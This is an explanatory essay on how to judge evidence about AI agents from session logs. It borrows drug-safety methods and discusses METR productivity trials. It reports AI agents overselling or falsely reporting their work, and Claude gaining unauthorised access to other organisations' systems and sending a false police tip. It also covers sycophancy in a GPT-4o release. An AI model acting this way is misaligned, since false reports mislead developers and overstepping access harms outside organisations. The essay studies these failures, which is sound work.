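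The 1.8% figure for overselling is also about a tenth of the rate that Tang and colleagues found for false reports. They labelled about 3,600 episodes as inaccurate self-reporting, or about 18 per 100 sessions. Some of the gap comes from counting episodes rather than sessions, but most of it probably comes from the definitions. Transluce counted only severe cases, while Tang and colleagues included any false report that a developer objected to. Transluce could also count false reports that the developer never noticed, which would tend to narrow the gap.

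Greenblatt said that agents often oversold their work. The Transluce study doesn't confirm or refute this, even though its average of 1.8% sounds low, because that average is compatible with both of the following situations.

| Type of session | Share of sessions | Severe overselling if difficulty matters | Severe overselling if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard tasks with long autonomous runs | 3% | 40% | 1.8% |
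| Everything else | 97% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| All sessions | 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

If difficulty matters this much, Greenblatt could see severe overselling in 40% of his sessions while most developers almost never see it. Otherwise, his experience would be very unusual. The severity threshold also makes the comparison harder, because some of what he described might not meet it. For example, the supposed conversion to asynchronous code misled him, but he found out before it did any damage.

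The study does show that severe overselling also happens to users whose instructions and projects differ from Greenblatt's. To test whether it happens as often as he suggests, someone would need to apply the rubric to his transcripts and to SWE-chat sessions with similar tasks. Transluce published its rubrics, so Greenblatt could score his own transcripts.

The rate is more likely to undercount severe cases than to overcount them. The second model examined only cases that the first had marked severe, so it could remove cases but not add any, and the rubric required the judge to choose the lower severity when unsure. The team also found misleading omissions hard to detect, because the judge had to check the entire transcript to establish that something was missing.

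### What only the developer can see

Some behaviour is too rare to study even in SWE-chat. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study, used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude. It used a model to look for conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their view of reality.

About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, showed the potential for severe distortion. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one such conversation or none, but 1.5 million would contain about 1,140, which is enough to compare different kinds of use. Software development and other technical subjects made up about 40% of conversations but carried minimal risk. Most field reports in this area come from programmers' logs, which are therefore a poor place to look for the problem.

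The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion. This figure measures potential rather than actual harm, and the study found signs of actual disempowerment at lower rates. It also counts conversations rather than people, so somebody like Allan Brooks could account for dozens. The 100 million is an assumption about a hypothetical chatbot, whose users might differ from Claude's.

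The study is still much better evidence about frequency than the 19 chat logs from people harmed by chatbots, because it included people whether or not they had been harmed. But the 19 logs cover weeks or months of each person's conversations, so they are better evidence about how a delusion develops.

A company can still overlook something important in its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

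In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is limited evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. But it covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts as the first search, so if there were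 many similar incidents, it probably would have found more.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour, including cases where Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached restricted data or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal.

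In one case, reported by Fortune and The Business Times in October 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A person watching that session could have seen the problem immediately. Anthropic had the log all along, but someone had to search it for the right thing to find the problem.

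### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI's large-scale measurements of a GPT-4o update were reassuring, but a few people's impressions were not. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

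On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. Before the release, its standard evaluations had looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The tests that OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include one for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

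A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured the same thing more precisely. People tend to like flattery, at least at first, so sycophancy can raise a model's user approval score. Training for the update had even used approval, through an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

This case is weak evidence that companies should trust their testers over their data. The testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. The case is also famous because they turned out to be right. Nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about releases that turned out to be fine, and if they feel uneasy about every release, their unease in April 2025 was little evidence of a problem. OpenAI could still have followed up on it by giving the old and new models a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes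 a bad idea, and checking whether the new one agreed more often.

### What more sessions would fix

Suppose a research team could make its study ten times as large. Whether this would help depends on the problem.

| Problem | Effect of ten times as many sessions | What else would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users and projects differ | Large improvement if the sessions come from new users, little if they come from the same ones | A few sessions each from many people |
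| The failure is rare | About ten times as many cases to study | Searching where the failure is most likely |
| Only some people share their logs | None, if the same kinds of people keep sharing | A random sample drawn by the provider |
| The judge makes mistakes | None | People checking a sample of its labels |
| Nobody notices the failure | None, if the study relies on objections | Rerunning the code or tests |
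| Outsiders can't see the data | None | Giving independent researchers access |

The number of users in a log study matters as well as the number of sessions, because sessions from the same user tend to be similar. Anthropic's coding study has 400,000 sessions, only about 1.7 per person, so this clustering reduces its effective sample size very little. SWE-chat has about 30 sessions per person, so clustering can reduce its effective sample size much more.

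The three studies of published coding logs share some of their data, so they aren't independent samples. More than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used come from SWE-chat, as do many of Transluce's. If early adopters of Entire work in an unusual way, all three studies will reflect it, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were separate.

Judge error distorts a measured failure rate most when the failure is rare. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of 2,000 sessions, and a judge catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other sessions. In a million sessions, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only 31% of the flagged sessions would be real cases, and the measured rate would be nearly three times the true one. Using ten million sessions would reduce the margin of error but would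 not correct this overestimate.

People can correct for false alarms by reading a few hundred of the flagged sessions. Estimating how many cases the judge missed is much harder. In this example, 50 missed cases are spread among more than 998,000 unflagged sessions, so a reader would have to go through about 20,000 of them to find one. This is probably why studies tend to report how many of the flagged cases were real and give less information about how many were missed.

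To check for missed cases, Tang and colleagues had two people look for additional episodes in 30 sessions. The average rating was 1.77, where 2 meant that the model had found everything. But they looked for breakdowns that the developer had objected to, so failures that nobody noticed couldn't lower the rating.

The developer-held studies avoid some of these problems, but outsiders can't see the sessions and have to take much of the studies' content on trust. Anthropic itself can't see whether people kept the code or whether it worked after the session ended. In its October report, Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details of what happened, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but it means nobody else can reread the transcripts and disagree, as anyone can with a public SWE-chat session. The January incident came to light because METR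 was about to receive the transcripts, though it had not yet read any of them.

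## From a single case to a test

Doctors had to interpret single cases long before AI users did. If a patient takes a new drug and develops a rash a week later, the doctor can't be sure that the drug caused it. A trial may never settle the question if the reaction is rare, and other patients are taking the drug in the meantime. Doctors have therefore developed rules for reporting single cases, judging them and turning them into experiments, and most of these rules also work for session logs.

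### What a case report is good for

A case report describes one patient, and a case series describes several. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) argues that both are very sensitive to new phenomena but less specific. Doctors who write up whatever surprises them will catch many new side effects but also report many coincidences. Vandenbroucke credits case reports with prompting most, if not all, of a series of drug withdrawals shortly before he wrote.

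An observation is surprising only if someone expected something else. Vandenbroucke calls this expectation a "mental" control group, and he wants authors to state it, even if only in rough numbers. He also wants each report to have a single message. By this standard, "I checked 300 earlier sessions and found no false test reports, but this week I found 4 in 20" is a better field report than a list of forty complaints.

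A striking first case can mislead people for a long time. In 1888, Paul Ehrlich described the first known case of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, in a young pregnant woman. Pregnancy was still on the list of possible causes a century later. Vandenbroucke and others pointed out that there were few further cases, given how many women had been pregnant since. In several of these cases, the anaemia neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor returned with the next one.

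Vandenbroucke also describes a "rule of four" from research on how doctors discovered occupational diseases. A doctor or agency is likely to notice a new hazard unaided only after seeing at least four cases in a fairly short time, and only if the hazard makes the illness at least four times as likely. If the same holds for developers, few would notice an agent's failure rate doubling from 5% to 10%, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence against a change of that size.

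Some single cases need no confirmation. In *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, Aronson and Hauben (2006) identify four types of drug reaction where one well-documented case can establish the cause, and session logs have rough equivalents of these.

| Type of evidence | Medical example | Rough equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The damage contains the drug | A kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene | The log contains the command that deleted the folder |
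| The place or pattern of the damage fits only the drug | A mouth ulcer where aspirin touched the skin | Thai characters appear in the middle of an English reply |
| A physical test reproduces the damage | Skin reacts to the drug and ultraviolet light together, but to neither alone | A command fails every time in one shell and works in another |
| The infection matches the product | The patient has the same microbe as a contaminated batch | A leaked password matches one in the agent's commit |

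Aronson and Hauben warn that a drug can also be present without having caused the harm. A stone with only a trace of triamterene may have formed for other reasons, just as an agent's delete command may have run on a folder that was already empty. They add that researchers still need separate data to find out how often such a reaction happens.

### How often published suspicions hold up

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, found 47 anecdotal reports of new drug reactions in four leading medical journals from 1963. Eighteen years after the reports were published, he judged 35 of them clearly correct. Vandenbroucke calls this record "amazingly good".

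The figure is less impressive than it looks, because Venning had accepted 28 of the 35 based on the original reports alone. He searched for later evidence only on the 19 reports he doubted, and it verified 7 of them, or 37%. Nine of the 12 that remained unverified each described a single patient.

Some of those 12 may still be true. One report blamed oral contraceptives for hair loss, which is so common that further anecdotes couldn't show whether the contraceptives caused it. Another 1963 report, linking oral contraceptives to heart attacks, was right, but researchers took seven years to verify it and 13 to win general acceptance. As with hair loss, forgotten instructions are common. They occur with every model behind a coding agent, so another thousand examples won't show that a particular update caused them.

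Later reviews found that researchers rarely follow up published suspicions. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) examined 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. About six years later, 52 had received no further detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. One drug reference book had nevertheless added warnings about 15 of the 63, only one of which had been confirmed.

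More data didn't solve the problem. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) reviewed suspicions that came from large databases of voluntary reports. Researchers had searched these for reactions that made up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The review found 56 new suspicions and no study that confirmed any of them. Loke and colleagues note that anyone can run hundreds of such comparisons quickly, without having a hypothesis or knowing how many people took the drug.

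These reviews show that publishing a suspicion rarely leads someone else to test it, though they don't show that the suspicions were false. With AI models there is also less time to run a test, because the provider may replace the version first. A user who wants an answer will often have to run the test themselves.

### Effects too large to need a trial

Sometimes a before-and-after comparison is enough. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes loose within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, then:

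rate ratio = rate with treatment / rate without treatment = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440

The 0.5 replaces a zero, because the bead had never come out by itself. The probability that it would have come out in those ten seconds anyway is about 1 in 720. Parents and doctors are more likely to report successes than failures, so this one case exaggerates how well the method works. In the only case series Glasziou and colleagues found, it worked for 15 of 19 children, and they still consider that enough to recommend it without a trial.

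"When are randomised trials unnecessary?" suggests trusting a comparison without randomisation if the rate ratio is above 10 and chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Simulations suggest that hidden differences between the groups would have to be implausibly strong to create a ratio that large. The paper acknowledges that the threshold is a matter of judgement. Non-randomised comparisons had misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, but in both cases the ratio was only about 2.

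The method works best for stable conditions, such as a stuck bead. Migraines come and go, so a patient may feel better after a useless treatment. Some agent failures are also stable. If every command fails because the agent is using the wrong shell's syntax, and the next fifty work after the developer names the shell in the project instructions, nobody needs a trial to show that the instruction fixed the problem.

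Most complaints about agents involve intermittent failures, and few of the changes are tenfold. In Vanik's logs, edits without a recent read became 5.4 times as common between the first and last periods, and interrupts became 6.6 times as common. His phrase-catching script fired far more often, easily enough to pass the tenfold threshold, but it may not have existed in the earlier period.

### Withdrawal and re-exposure

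A drug becomes a stronger suspect if a patient's rash fades when they stop taking it, and a much stronger one if the rash returns when they take it again. Doctors call these steps dechallenge and rechallenge. Venning considers rechallenge the most satisfactory way to establish a cause, but it was the convincing evidence in only five of his 47 reports. Doctors can seldom justify restarting a drug that may have harmed the patient.

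A developer can usually switch a setting off and on again in a few minutes, using some tokens. Failures that do damage, such as deleting a database, are the exception, and the developer should try to reproduce them only on a copy.

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) puts both steps into a questionnaire with ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

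Suppose a developer suspects that changing the effort level from high to medium made an agent skip tests. The table adapts the questions to this case and uses the scores from the US National Institutes of Health worksheet *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. Unknown answers score 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Developer's answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have earlier reports established the link? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
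| Did the problem start after the change? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| Did it improve when the developer undid the change? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| Did it return when the developer made the change again? | +2 | −1 | Yes | +2 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Yes | −1 |
| Did it also return after a sham change? | −1 | +1 | Unknown | 0 |
| Was the setting at a level known to cause trouble? | +1 | 0 | Unknown | 0 |
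| Was it worse at a still lower effort level? | +1 | 0 | Yes | +1 |
| Did a similar change cause it before? | +1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm that it happened? | +1 | 0 | Yes, the log | +1 |

The total is 6, or "probable". Before the developer changed the setting, the case would have scored only 2, or "possible", based on the timing, the log and the other possible explanations. Most published complaints about an update stop at that stage.

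The questionnaire made judgements much more consistent. Two doctors and four pharmacists assessed 63 published cases, first using ordinary definitions of "probable" and the other categories, then using the questionnaire. Any two of them agreed on 41% to 57% of cases with the definitions and 83% to 92% with the questionnaire. They disagreed most about whether something else could have caused the reaction, which is also the hardest question to answer about an agent.

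Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that raters who agree could all be wrong, and they had no independent way to find out which reactions the drugs had caused. NIH notes that the scale is less accurate for liver injuries than a tool designed for them. The scale's weights reflect experience with drugs, so a developer should treat the adapted version as a checklist and not rely much on the total score.

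The adapted questions also have a specific weakness when a failure is intermittent. Suppose an agent skips the tests in 30% of runs whatever the effort level. The developer sees it happen at medium effort, switches to high and tries once, then switches back and tries once more. The probability that the problem disappears and returns on cue is:

0.7 × 0.3 = 21%

About one developer in five would therefore wrongly conclude that something with no effect was the cause. The remedy is to switch many times and count the results.

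### Where a model differs from a patient

An AI provider may ship a new client or change its servers while a developer is comparing effort settings. If the developer spends a week at medium, a week at high and another at medium, such a change could affect one setting more than the other. Switching between the settings several times a day, in random order, makes any change likely to affect both about equally. Random order also protects medical trials from outside changes, but it matters more here because an AI product can itself change without notice, while a drug's ingredients stay the same.

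The other difference favours the developer, who can restore the code to an earlier commit, open a new session and run the same request at both settings from an identical starting point, and can repeat this a hundred times. A doctor can't return a patient to the state they were in before the first dose. The illness progresses and the drug may linger, so doctors often have to leave a gap between treatments.

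The reset has to be complete. If the first run leaves its fix on the disk, the second run will start with the work already done. Databases, the product's memory feature and any notes the agent wrote for later sessions can also carry information from one run to the next.

Replays have a limit that drug trials don't. In a long session, the developer's second message responds to the agent's first reply, so it may no longer make sense if the agent replies differently in the replay. Replays therefore work best for requests that start a long autonomous run, or for testing the agent's next reply at one point in a recorded conversation, as Moore and colleagues did with their chat logs. They are much less useful for studying a failure that develops over twenty exchanges.

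### N-of-one trials

In an n-of-one trial, a single patient receives two or more treatments in random order so that they can be compared. A patient with chronic pain might take a drug for two weeks and a placebo for two weeks, then repeat the pair several times. A pharmacist prepares identical capsules and keeps the order secret until the end. N-of-one trials are one kind of single-case design, a group that also includes studies that start and stop a treatment several times on a fixed schedule.

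Each feature of the trial deals with a particular source of error.

- Random order stops the treatment from coinciding with something else, such as the weather or a deadline.
- Blinding stops the patient's hopes from affecting the results. Aronson and Hauben note that a single positive rechallenge is worth more if the patient doesn't know about it or if the doctor also tries a placebo.
- Repeated periods show whether a difference keeps coming back.
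- An outcome fixed in advance stops the patient from picking whichever symptom happened to improve.

A small number of periods can't prove much. If the treatment does nothing, each pair is equally likely to favour the drug or the placebo. The probability that all k pairs favour the same one is:

2 × (1/2)ᵏ

The probability that every pair agrees by chance is 6.3% for five pairs and 3.1% for six. A trial analysed this way therefore needs at least six pairs to get below the usual 5% threshold, even if every pair agrees.

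Some treatments can be compared with a control in the same patient at the same time. Glasziou and colleagues mention a study of yellow nail syndrome in which one patient had vitamin E solution on three nails and the same solution without the vitamin on three others. Running two copies of the same task side by side is similar, except that the copies, unlike the nails, start out identical.

The person who scores the results needs to be blind to which setting produced them, especially if they have already complained in public about one of the settings. The agent doesn't need a placebo, as long as nothing in its prompt mentions the comparison.

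### Forty tasks at two effort settings

Suppose the developer wants to know whether high effort gives better results than medium on their own work. Before running anything, they write down the following plan.

1. List every task from the past three months that began with a single request and whose code they can restore. Draw 40 at random.
2. Run each task once at medium and once at high effort, within the same hour, with a coin flip deciding which goes first. Keep the model identifier, client version and project instructions the same.
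3. Count a run as a success if the code passes tests that the agent can't see and the final message makes no false claim about testing. A script runs the tests. A colleague checks the messages without knowing the setting.
4. Finish all 40 tasks before looking at the totals.

Drawing the tasks at random keeps the developer from favouring memorable failures. If the developer reran only old failures at high effort, regression to the mean would make high effort look better than it is. Running both settings afresh avoids this bias.

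The invented results are as follows.

| | High effort succeeded | High effort failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium effort succeeded | 21 | 3 |
| Medium effort failed | 12 | 4 |

High effort succeeded on 33 tasks (82.5%) and medium on 24 (60%). Both settings had the same result on 25 tasks. Of the other 15, high effort alone succeeded on 12 and medium alone on 3.

If the effort level made no difference, each of those 15 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. An exact test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3. For 12 or more wins by high effort:

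P = (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads in 15 flips. Since medium effort could equally have come out ahead, the developer doubles the result to get 3.5%. This is how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, not the probability that the effort level makes no difference.

The estimated gain is 22.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 40. High effort is probably better on these tasks, but the gain could be too small to justify the extra cost or large enough to change how the developer works. Medium effort failed 2.3 times as often as high effort. That is far below the ratio of 10 that would justify trusting an ordinary before-and-after comparison, so the developer needed the experiment.

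If high effort had won 9 times and medium effort 6, the test would have given 61%. This result wouldn't show that the settings are equally good, because the margin of error would run from 11 points in favour of medium to 26 points in favour of high.

The developer can also run all 40 tasks twice at high effort as a placebo test. The two rounds will differ on some tasks because of ordinary variation, but neither should win much more often. If the second round wins 11 to 1, the first probably left something behind that helped the second.

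If the developer runs each task several times to reduce the noise, they should average the results for each task before comparing the settings.

The answer applies to this developer's tasks of this type, with this version of the model and client. If nine of the 12 wins come from one repository with a slow test suite, it may apply mainly to that repository. It doesn't show that medium effort caused a particular failure last month, and it shows very little about other users.

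### Sixteen developers who felt faster

METR ran a trial of this kind in 2025, though it compared working with AI to working without it (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 experienced developers and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from a project they already worked on and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

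A developer can't do the same task twice without remembering the first attempt. METR therefore had to compare different tasks, which is why it needed so many of them. The developers completed 246, and METR measured:

change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1

| Source | Change in time with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
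| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed about 80, and on average needed 119.

They could tell which tasks would take long, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, probably because they never saw the same task done both with and without it. A power user who says that a model has made them slower, or that last month's version was better, has the same problem.

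The trial wasn't blind, since the developers knew whether they could use AI. Some said the experiment had led them to overuse it, but the slowdown was similar for those who used it normally. The developers also reported their own working times. METR recorded their screens to check on them and found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

The raw gap between the two groups of tasks was 34%. The tasks assigned to the AI group by coin flip were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 19%. With about 15 tasks per developer, the trial can't show much about any individual developer.

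The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The setting was also unusual, with projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and developers who had worked on them for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might speed up the same developers.

The lesson about impressions may still hold even if the slowdown does not, but it comes from very few people. This was the only study METR (2026) knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains in the same group. METR's survey of 349 technical workers in spring 2026 found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. They may have judged more accurately, or the earlier result may have made them too cautious.

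### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the experiment gave an unreliable signal. The estimates from METR (2026) were as follows.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
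| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and that these estimates probably understate the speed-up because the experiment had lost some developers and tasks.

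Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

The coin flip can't correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer holds back those three, even a perfectly randomised trial will show a saving of only 5%.

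The first trial had some of this problem too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they hadn't wanted to risk being assigned "no AI" on important or daunting tasks. The 19% slowdown may therefore have been smaller, or absent, across all the developers' work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how much selection could matter in the second trial. It puts METR's overall result at a 6% speed-up, which rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour large gains.

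Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Replaying tasks avoids most of these difficulties because an agent set to medium effort will still attempt the task. But replays measure only what the agent does, not the developer's own time, which is often what matters.

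METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back the tasks where AI helps most. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with none, and the 1.8 figure comes from a single task.
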